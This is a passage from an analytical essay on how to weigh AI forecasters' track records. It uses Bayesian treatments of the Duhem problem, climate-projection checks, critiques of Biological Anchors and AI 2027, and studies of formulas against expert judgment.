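The gain from weighting experts by their record comes from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-out questions, Cooke and his co-authors found an average calibration score of 0.43 for the weighted combinations and 0.54 for the equal ones. In one study, on San Diego, the weights did worse than a plain average at every split. Weighting by record probably helps a little when there are ten or more good seed questions. With three or four, a plain average is safer because the weights change so much from one question to the next.

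### Errors that lean and errors that scatter

Suppose a fourth expert, Dora, answers the same ten questions, all about how many months something will take. Her counts are 4, 5, 1 and 0. Her calibration score is 0.002, the same as Carl's, so she gets no weight either. But nine of the ten events came sooner than her median estimate, while Carl missed equally in both directions. An observer could improve Dora's forecasts by moving them earlier, but a similar shift wouldn't help Carl's. The classical model has no step that treats the two experts differently.

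Bias is error in a consistent direction, while noise is error that scatters. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built the BIN model, a statistical method that splits forecasting accuracy into bias, noise and the valid information a forecaster picks up. They applied it to the Good Judgment Project, which had tried to improve forecasts by training people, putting them in teams and grouping the top performers together. The project had intended all three to reduce bias. In a passage quoted by Commoncog, Satopää says that only teamwork did so, while all three reduced noise, and that the gains in accuracy were "overwhelmingly the result of noise reduction".

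Averaging has the same limitation. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that a simple average of many forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. If a thousand researchers all underestimate how fast AI will progress, their average will be too slow as well, and adding another thousand who share that bias won't correct it.

Two more hypothetical forecasters, Nadia and Felix, show what an observer can do about each kind of error. Both predict that four AI milestones will take 10, 12, 20 and 24 months.

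Nadia predicts that four milestones will take 10, 12, 20 and 24 months, and they take 5, 6, 10 and 12. Her last forecast is wrong by a year, and she would do badly on most scoring rules. But each milestone took exactly half the time she gave it, so her forecasts contain a lot of information. If she now says 18 months, the observer should plan for about nine.

Felix's milestones arrive in 3, 20, 12 and 40 months. The ratios of actual to predicted time are 0.30, 1.67, 0.60 and 1.67, with a geometric mean (the suitable average for ratios) of 0.84. Correcting for that changes his next prediction from 18 months to 15, but his errors still scatter around the corrected figure by a factor of about 2.3, so the range of one standard deviation either way is 7 to 35 months. No multiplier can reduce this scatter, so the observer should give his dates little weight.

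### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Real records are seldom as tidy as Nadia's. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published more gradeable AI forecasts than most people. She reported in Planned Obsolescence that her December 2024 predictions for the end of 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She had predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. Even with errors in both directions, she finished third among the survey's 421 forecasters.

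An observer who took Cotra's 2025 benchmark results as evidence of a steady bias would have lowered her benchmark forecasts for 2026. That would have made the most important one worse. Her median forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours, which by March she thought was much too low. The best AI system's time horizon had risen from about 5 hours in November to about 12 in February. METR's estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours) because its test contained few tasks that long, but Cotra no longer found it plausible that ten more months of progress would raise the time horizon to only 24 hours.

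In Planned Obsolescence, she attributes most of the error to one choice. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the trend since 2019. That turned 5 hours into 20, and she then added a little. The faster trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the trend during 2025 alone 54, both above the 40 hours she had named as her 80th percentile. She concluded that she should have extrapolated from the previous year instead of the previous seven. That mistake is specific and has a specific remedy, so it is more like Nadia's problem than Felix's. The size of the miss is still unclear because her new figure in March was another forecast, not a result.

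In mid-August she graded the ten tasks she had set in January, with help from two AI systems. This was her verdict:

| Area | Task given about 80% | By August | Task given about 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
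| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | On track | Make a longer film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a long, high-quality game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities look more accurate than that gap suggests. By August, AI had succeeded at two or three tasks in the easier group, where she expected about four successes by December, and arguably at one in the harder group, where she expected one. If AI also manages the four-minute film and the birthday party, she will have been close to right about how many tasks it would complete, though it will have completed them sooner than she expected.

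The errors also differ by subject. AI progress in mathematics ran well ahead of Cotra's forecasts, while progress in logistics and video was roughly on schedule. Moving all her dates earlier by the same amount would improve the mathematics forecasts but make the logistics and video forecasts less accurate. She declined to raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research, in proportion to how early some tasks were completed. She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI systems tend to do better on such tasks.

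### Who was too slow

Todd's review in October 2026 covered many more forecasters than Cotra's, and nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but AI did so in less than two years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd reckons that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

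Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year earlier. Results for time horizons, AI use at work and revenue all still looked compatible with his stated ranges, though his revenue forecast may turn out too high.

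No single multiplier would correct all five of Todd's forecasts. Two missed badly, both on hard tests with checkable answers. On one of these, FrontierMath, AI got close to his 2030 score in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. Halving his dates would have left that forecast much too slow and made the three better forecasts worse. An observer had good reason to correct his forecasts for hard tests with checkable answers, but not for revenue.

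Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 gives a different picture of the benchmarks. Besides the near-exact median on FrontierMath and the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, and the result was 1.13. They underestimated the result on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, predicting 60% when it was 72.6%. Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue, where the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the true figure. The group overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

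Part of the difference comes from who was forecasting. Half of Epoch AI's respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than the forecast Todd made eight months later for the end of 2026, and Todd was more optimistic than most of his panel. A correction that suits the average superforecaster would therefore be too large for Epoch AI's respondents.

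Grading forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates look too common. A forecast that is too slow can fail as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but one that is too fast can't fail until the deadline. Todd wrote two months before his end-of-2026 deadlines, and Cotra graded her tasks with more than four months left. Early grading can't explain away a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it could make a mixed record look one-sided. Epoch AI waited until 2025 was over, and its results were more mixed.

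### How much to correct

The amount of correction should depend on how many independent misses there are and how much they scatter. A standard statistical formula gives the share of the average error to correct for:

share = B² / (B² + S²/n)

B is how much biases usually vary from one forecaster to another, S is how much one forecaster's errors scatter, and n is the number of independent forecasts. For forecasts of dates, it is best to measure B and S in logarithms, because the errors are ratios. Suppose biases typically vary by a factor of 1.5 and a forecaster's errors scatter by a factor of 2.3, like Felix's. If one milestone arrives in half the predicted time, the observer should shorten the next forecast by 12%. If four milestones take half the predicted time on average, the cut should be 29%, and after sixteen it should be 42%. Nadia's errors hardly scatter, so after four such milestones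 the observer should cut her next forecast by nearly the full 50%. As with the XPT results, misses with a common cause are not independent, so n is smaller than the number of misses.

Even a large error may have a cause that won't recur. Cotra's revenue forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 1.8. Applying that factor to her median for December 2026 would raise it from $110 billion to $197 billion. But she suspects that the survey gave her a starting figure of $4.5 billion when the true figure was closer to $6.4 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion, the growth she predicted would have produced about $24 billion, which is too low by a factor of 1.26. Applying this smaller factor would raise her 2026 median to only about $139 billion.

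Forecasters also correct themselves, sometimes by too much. When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 system had jumped from about 2% to about 24% on FrontierMath, people were still filling in the survey that Epoch AI later reviewed. Their median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. In May 2025 the review's author overshot further, expecting a score clearly above 50%.

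The date of a forecast therefore matters. Todd says that his early forecasts were too slow because he had assumed progress would fall partway back to its pace before 2024 and had misjudged how benchmark scores rise (going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%). He had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Speeding up a forecast he made in 2026 to allow for his 2025 errors would correct the same mistakes twice.

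## Which of an expert's beliefs a failed prediction counts against

Todd could fix his forecasts because he had worked out which of his assumptions were wrong, which he didn't learn from the misses alone. A prediction nearly always follows from several beliefs together, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906. Logically, an expert can always keep a favourite belief by giving up another.

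Priya, another hypothetical forecaster, has a core theory that AI systems become good only at work for which someone has recorded a great many examples. She also assumes that no company will collect enough bookkeeping records to train an accounting system before 2027. This is an auxiliary assumption, a premise outside the core theory that she needs to get a prediction from it. Based on the two together, she gives AI a 5% chance of closing a mid-sized company's yearly accounts by the end of 2026. She concludes from the core theory alone that AI won't replace most managers by 2035, since hardly anyone records what managers do.

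In November 2026 an AI system closes the accounts. How much less should an observer now believe her about managers?

### Sharing out the blame

The philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979 how Bayes' rule can divide the blame. Suppose that before November the observer gave Priya's core theory a probability of 0.9 and her auxiliary assumption 0.6, and thought that neither had any bearing on the other. The observer agrees that the accounts had a 5% chance if both beliefs were true, and gives them a 50% chance otherwise. That leaves four possibilities:

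| Core | Auxiliary | Probability before | Chance of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.105 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.700 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.078 |

The products add up to 0.257, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The core now has a probability of 0.105 + 0.700, or about 0.81. The auxiliary has a probability of 0.105 + 0.117, or about 0.22, so the failed prediction counts mostly against the auxiliary.

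Suppose the observer thinks Priya's conclusion about managers has a probability of 0.8 if her core theory is right and 0.3 if it isn't. Before November, the conclusion's overall probability was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75. It is now about 0.70, a drop of only five percentage points, even though she gave a 5% probability to something that happened.

Other starting numbers give very different answers:

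| What changes | Core after | Auxiliary after | Conclusion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| The auxiliary starts at 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| The core starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.41 (from 0.60) |
| The result had a 90% chance if the core was false | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| The auxiliary starts at 0.95 and the result had a 90% chance if the core was false | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
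| The result had a 5% chance whenever the auxiliary was true, even if the core was false | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

A failed prediction counts against the expert's core theory when the auxiliary assumption was hard to doubt, and it counts more if rival theories had predicted the actual result. In the last row, the rival theories would have led to the same failed prediction as Priya's, so the failure doesn't count against her core theory.

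The last row resembles Dorling's own example. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that the moon was speeding up in a way that Newton's theory couldn't fully explain. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and gives 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling guesses that only about 2% of the belief in rival theories belonged to ones that could have explained the moon's motion any better. Newton's theory then falls to 0.897 and the auxiliary to about 0.003. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. Dorling argues that how far a belief should fall depends more on how well its alternatives would have explained the result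 than on how shaky the belief was.

Dorling uses Marx as an example of a failed prediction that counts against the main theory rather than an auxiliary assumption. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory had predicted, and Marx couldn't blame an auxiliary assumption without also giving up his forecast of revolution.

Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation in 2001. It ignores everything about the result except that it rules out the core and the auxiliary both being true:

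new probability of the core = old probability × (1 − probability of the auxiliary if the core is true) / (1 − probability that both are true)

For Priya this gives 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.78, close to the 0.81 above. But it gives 0.78 whether the rival theories predicted the result or made it just as unlikely, while the full calculation gives between 0.70 and 0.90. Strevens did this deliberately, to isolate one effect of the evidence. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that the simplification is much stronger than it looks and leaves out too much of the problem. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two treatments, also favors Dorling's. I think Dorling's is clearly better for judging AI experts, because what the expert's opponents predicted is often the most useful thing an observer knows.

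A more basic complaint is that where the blame falls depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who admires Priya's theory will blame the auxiliary and someone who never liked it will blame the core, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the Bayesian approach therefore doesn't solve the problem, and that scientists often do solve it by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) makes the related case that auxiliaries can gain or lose support independently. I don't see why an observer has to choose between separate tests and Bayes' rule. If someone checks whether a company collected all those ledgers, the result replaces the 0.6, and the observer can still apply Bayes' rule.

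### Climate projections, where the parts could be tested

Global warming projections are a good example of separate testing. A projection combines physics (how much the planet warms for a given forcing) with an assumption about how much forcing people will cause. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Physics can't predict how much coal people will burn, so a projection can fail because of the emissions assumption alone.

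*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001 with later observations. Ten were consistent with observed warming over time, but 14 were consistent when judged on warming per unit of forcing, which largely removes the effect of wrong emissions assumptions.

The most famous of these projections came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who presented it to the US Senate in 1988. The middle of his three scenarios, which he called "perhaps the most plausible", overestimated the warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because Hansen expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). Correcting for this by simple division (1.54/1.27) leaves the projection about 21% too warm. That error is within the uncertainty,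 so the projected warming per unit of forcing is consistent with observations, although this doesn't prove the physics exactly right.

An observer in 2017 should therefore have discounted Hansen's view of future emissions a lot and his view of how the climate responds to them only a little. Anyone who planned sea walls using his middle scenario would still have planned for too much warming.

The test of warming per unit of forcing sometimes excuses forecasters and sometimes counts against them. A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider showed too little warming on both tests because the physics was at fault, with their climate model responding unusually weakly to carbon dioxide. Mitchell's 1970 projection got the temperature almost exactly right but failed the test of warming per unit of forcing. Several projections of that period ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made the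 response too strong, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. These errors cancelled, much as they did in one version of Ines's spreadsheet. The average score across all 17 projections was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is perfect.

The method has limits too. Hansen's low scenario held forcing roughly constant after 2000, and correcting for that made the projection look worse. According to RealClimate (2019), the correction doesn't work well when forcing doesn't rise steadily, and the true forcing is uncertain, mostly because of aerosols (small particles in the air).

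When an AI forecast fails, it is seldom this easy to tell whether the expert was wrong about the conditions or about their effects. Hansen had published his emissions assumptions, and other people later measured emissions independently of his temperature predictions. An AI expert who predicts something "by 2030, if spending keeps doubling" rather than just "by 2030" lets observers make the same check.

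### What went wrong in Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report is the closest AI equivalent. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a person with 2020 methods, using several biological comparisons, including the computation a human brain does and the computation all animal brains did over the history of evolution. It then estimated when a company could afford that much, given rising budgets, cheaper computing and better training methods. Multiplying the growth from these three sources gives the growth in "effective compute", the computation available after adjusting for how efficiently it can be used.

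Critics in 2020 mostly attacked the biological comparisons. Scott Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten finds that these hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest ones roughly cancelled out and using the human brain alone would barely have changed the answer. Cotra was fairly close on budgets and on the price of computing. The bad error was assuming that training efficiency would improve by 30% a year.

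That number had a weak basis, as Cotra said at the time. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the calculation. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the figure because she expected such gains to be harder on a much broader task. Later work found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard problems than on easy ones. The image recognition study had measured progress on an easy problem, so even 68% would have been far too low.

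A rough calculation can show how much of the error in the date came from this one assumption. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The best figure for the growth that forecasters expected is probably the 2.5-fold a year in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 reworking of a forecasting model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's. Alexander gives 3.6-fold, but he also uses that number for the actual growth in physical computing power, and it would have put the date near 2042, not in the 2050s. If better methods contributed 1.3-fold of the 2.5, physical computing power contributed about 1.9-fold. Alexander's review gives the actual figures as 3.0-fold for better methods and 3.6-fold for physical computing power.

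| What gets corrected | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| Training efficiency only | 5.8-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Physical computing power only | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Both | 10.8-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the training efficiency assumption removes 14 of the 18 years of error if it is corrected first, but only six if it is corrected second. Neither order is the right one, so there is no single answer to how much of the error that assumption caused. Alexander is still right that correcting it alone would have made the predicted date fairly close.

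Errors in growth rates distort a forecast far more than errors in starting points. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, reported that her starting figure for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold error shifts a forecast by only about two and a half years.

Alexander also reports that Davidson's version gives 2030 with the correct growth rates. He seems to mean the recalculation in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, but there the new growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Getting to about 2030 also required an estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the work in AI research, which the post describes as hard to ground in evidence.

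A reader in 2026 should discount the report's date in the 2050s and its confidence, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Alexander quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had pointed out that the calculation used single values for some uncertain growth rates when it should have used ranges. The core idea, that AI improves fairly regularly as effective compute grows, has held up well. Its main rival in 2020 was the view that this kind of AI would soon stall, and fast progress is much stronger evidence against that view than against Cotra's. Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner, partly because he thought researchers would discover a new approach before the 2050s. According to Alexander, no such discovery has happened, but Yudkowsky deserves credit for being right that the report's date was too late.

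Alexander concludes that an explicit forecast can have a nearly correct structure and still give a useless date because of one number. He thinks such forecasts should still shift people's opinions slightly. He is hardest on critics who saw that the calculation could be wrong and concluded that they had nothing to worry about, when it was just as possible that AI would arrive earlier than forecast.

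### Telling a repair from an excuse

As far as anyone can tell, Cotra's report had one wrong input and the theory behind it is fine. But people also give this explanation when the theory is at fault. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell the difference. A repair is progressive if the repaired theory makes predictions that the old version didn't, and at least some of them come true. It is degenerating if it only accounts for the failure that prompted it.

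In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. Observers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier then noticed that Mercury's orbit was off as well and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had defended Newton's theory in the same way both times, and nobody could have known before looking through a telescope that he was right only about Neptune. Gershman (2019) points out that psychologists usually see this way of defending a theory as a flaw in human reasoning, but that it can also lead to discoveries.

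Priya might say that some company must have secretly gathered millions of ledgers. That is a fair repair because it implies two things she hadn't predicted before, that the ledgers exist and that the same system should do badly on work that leaves few records, such as settling a dispute with a supplier. If both are true, her core theory is better supported than it was in October. If she instead says that closing the accounts isn't real accounting, she protects the theory from this result without predicting anything. Dorling makes a similar complaint about later Marxists, who in his view switched from talking about living standards to an undefined notion of "power".

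Cotra's revision meets about half of this test so far. Its higher rate of efficiency growth came from measurements of AI training, not from working backwards from the date, which counts strongly in its favour. The new date of about 2030 is itself a prediction that could fail.

Lakatos set no deadline, and a theory can do badly for a while and then recover, so an observer can't use his test to decide when to stop accepting repairs. The Bayesian calculation gives some guidance. If Priya misses three times, with the same numbers each time, and blames a different auxiliary assumption for each miss, the probability of her core theory falls from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.66, then to 0.47. If one false auxiliary assumption lay behind all three misses, it would still be 0.78. An expert's core theory therefore loses much more credibility when every miss needs a new explanation than when the same mistake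 explains them all, even if each new explanation is plausible by itself.

### What if the expert's stated reasons aren't the real ones?

This reasoning assumes that the expert has correctly reported which beliefs support which. Priya may have started with a feeling that AI is overrated and found the theory about records later. In that case, her forecast about accounts and her conclusion about managers both come from that feeling, not from the auxiliary assumption.

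In the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten, a reader objected that social pressure might have more or less settled the date in the 2050s beforehand. If Cotra had got the efficiency figure right, she would then have adjusted some other input until the answer sounded reasonable again. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to dishonesty, and noted that her later revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander apparently replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less, because only one suitable study of efficiency existed when she wrote, so she had little freedom to choose a different number. The reader answered that she had plenty of room to adjust other inputs, since her 2022 update had shortened her timelines through about five other changes, none of which was simply a higher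 rate of efficiency growth.

I think the reader has the stronger argument in that exchange. In her update, Cotra lowered the bar for what counts as transformative AI and gave more weight to the idea that scaling up language models might be enough. Both were judgment calls that she could have made in 2020. She also listed social pressures on herself in both directions. She suspected that she was revising too slowly because big changes would make her earlier views look unreasonable, and she noticed that most of her friends already expected AI soon. But the fact that she could adjust the inputs doesn't prove that she did so to reach a date she already had in mind, and the reader admitted that this suspicion is very hard to disprove.

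An observer can allow for the possibility without settling it. If a single hunch lay behind everything Priya said, the miss can't be blamed on an auxiliary assumption. Starting from the same 0.9, the hunch falls to 0.47 after the accounts close, and her conclusion about managers falls from 0.75 to 0.54 instead of 0.70. Someone who can't decide, after the miss, whether her stated reasons are the real ones should end up about halfway between 0.54 and 0.70, at 0.62, which is a noticeably bigger discount than her own account of her reasoning justifies.

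Reasons that an expert published before the miss deserve more trust than reasons that appeared afterwards, and a public spreadsheet like Cotra's lets anyone change an input and see whether the predicted date moves. The observer can also watch how the expert responds to new evidence. Priya says that her view about managers depends on her theory about records. If somebody shows that the accounting system learned from only a few dozen ledgers, and she remains just as sure about managers, then her view didn't depend on the theory.

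## When a forecasting model fails and the forecaster's judgment remains

Anyone can check a published calculation like Cotra's input by input, but its author's judgment is much harder to inspect. When the calculation fails, some observers conclude that the author reasons badly in general. Others conclude that nobody should have tried to calculate such a thing, and that the author's hunches deserve more weight than before. The second conclusion only makes sense if judgment tends to beat calculation, and psychologists have spent seventy years testing whether it does.

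### Formulas against judgment

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting how people would turn out. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas.

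Meehl allowed for an exception to relying on formulas. A formula's prediction that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday may be sound given its data, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An expert who overrides a calculation is in effect claiming to know a similarly decisive fact that the calculation leaves out.

These results apply only partly to AI. Researchers fitted most of those formulas to many past cases with known outcomes, but nobody has a few hundred past cases of AI automating AI research. The inputs to Ines's spreadsheet were mostly her own guesses, so when the spreadsheet fails, some of her judgment has failed too. The benefit of consistency does carry over, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, which removes one source of noise.

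The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants with two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the recent trend. Individual participants didn't beat the algorithms. That is a poor result for unaided judgment, but extending a trend isn't a safe way to forecast AI either. In March 2025 Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and those also turned out too slow.

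### What people do after seeing a formula err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments on how people react when a formula makes mistakes. In some, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In others, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical formula predicted the same outcomes. Before the round that counted for money, some participants saw how the formula performed, some saw how a person performed (usually themselves), some saw both and some neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the formula or the person.

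In the first experiment, about two-thirds of the people who hadn't seen the formula perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Yet the human predictions contained between 15% and 97% more error than the formula's, depending on the experiment. Many participants chose the person even after seeing the formula do better, because they lost confidence in the formula much faster than in a human who made bigger mistakes.

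Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph or predicted how popular a song would be, and then received advice. They moved their answers further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own estimate. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

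The two sets of findings are fairly consistent, because Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, and most of Dietvorst's also preferred the formula until they saw its errors. So an observer who learns that a forecasting model gave a tiny probability to something that happened should expect to overreact. But Dietvorst's formula was better than the people, and nobody knows in advance whether an AI forecast will be. Before dropping the model's calculation, an observer should check what the forecaster's unaided judgment predicted.

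### AI 2027 and its revisions

Since 2025, the AI Futures Project has published its calculations separately from its members' judgments, which makes this check possible. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasting model behind the scenario predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he explained that he had pushed it later to allow for "unknown unknowns".

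Critics soon attacked how the group had built the calculation. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal (2025), examined it at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One disputed point was that the forecasting model gave weight to the possibility that the length of task AI can do grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and every later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, then infinitely many doublings fit into 5/0.1 = 50 months. AI then passes every possible target within about four years, however short the tasks it starts with, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve.

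The group argued that growth probably does speed up at long task lengths, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks looks easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted a few mistakes, rejected most of the criticism and denied that the problems made it a bad forecasting model. By August 2026 the group had moved somewhat towards the critics' view. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists disagreement about this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task lengths, because different assumptions lead to vastly different predictions.

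A replacement came in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old calculation, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then. Replying to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, one member, apparently Kokotajlo, wrote that his own date had moved only from 2027 to 2029. He added that he was eager to get real-world data on these early speedups to compare with the calculation's predictions.

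The newspaper stories about a retreat followed in January. Besides the mix-up over the year 2027, several of them attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when it was based on Lifland's inputs. The group has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. But the stories were right that the dates had moved, as Lifland's median for AGI had gone from 2031 to 2035 in nine months.

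In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had described. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied on benchmark scores and data centres. On the measure closest to the scenario's main claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, the group's own estimate was only 17% of what it had predicted. A reply, apparently by someone who co-wrote the scenario, noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

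Then the dates began to move back. These were the medians for AI automating all coding:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to new measurements, which led them to shorten their estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also cut the task length that he thought full automation would require from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so the calculation partly reflects his impressions.

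The August update added two methods, one based on revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo guessed that uplift stood at 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

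Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have given November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed that growth was slower. He was struck that all three methods in the full calculation "independently" gave similar dates, and became slightly more confident, but the methods weren't very independent because the same person had guessed the inputs to each. The group admitted that it might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views, though it had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing them.

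### A result with less than a 4% chance

In November METR published the kind of data that Kokotajlo had wanted. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews to study whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its AI systems on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

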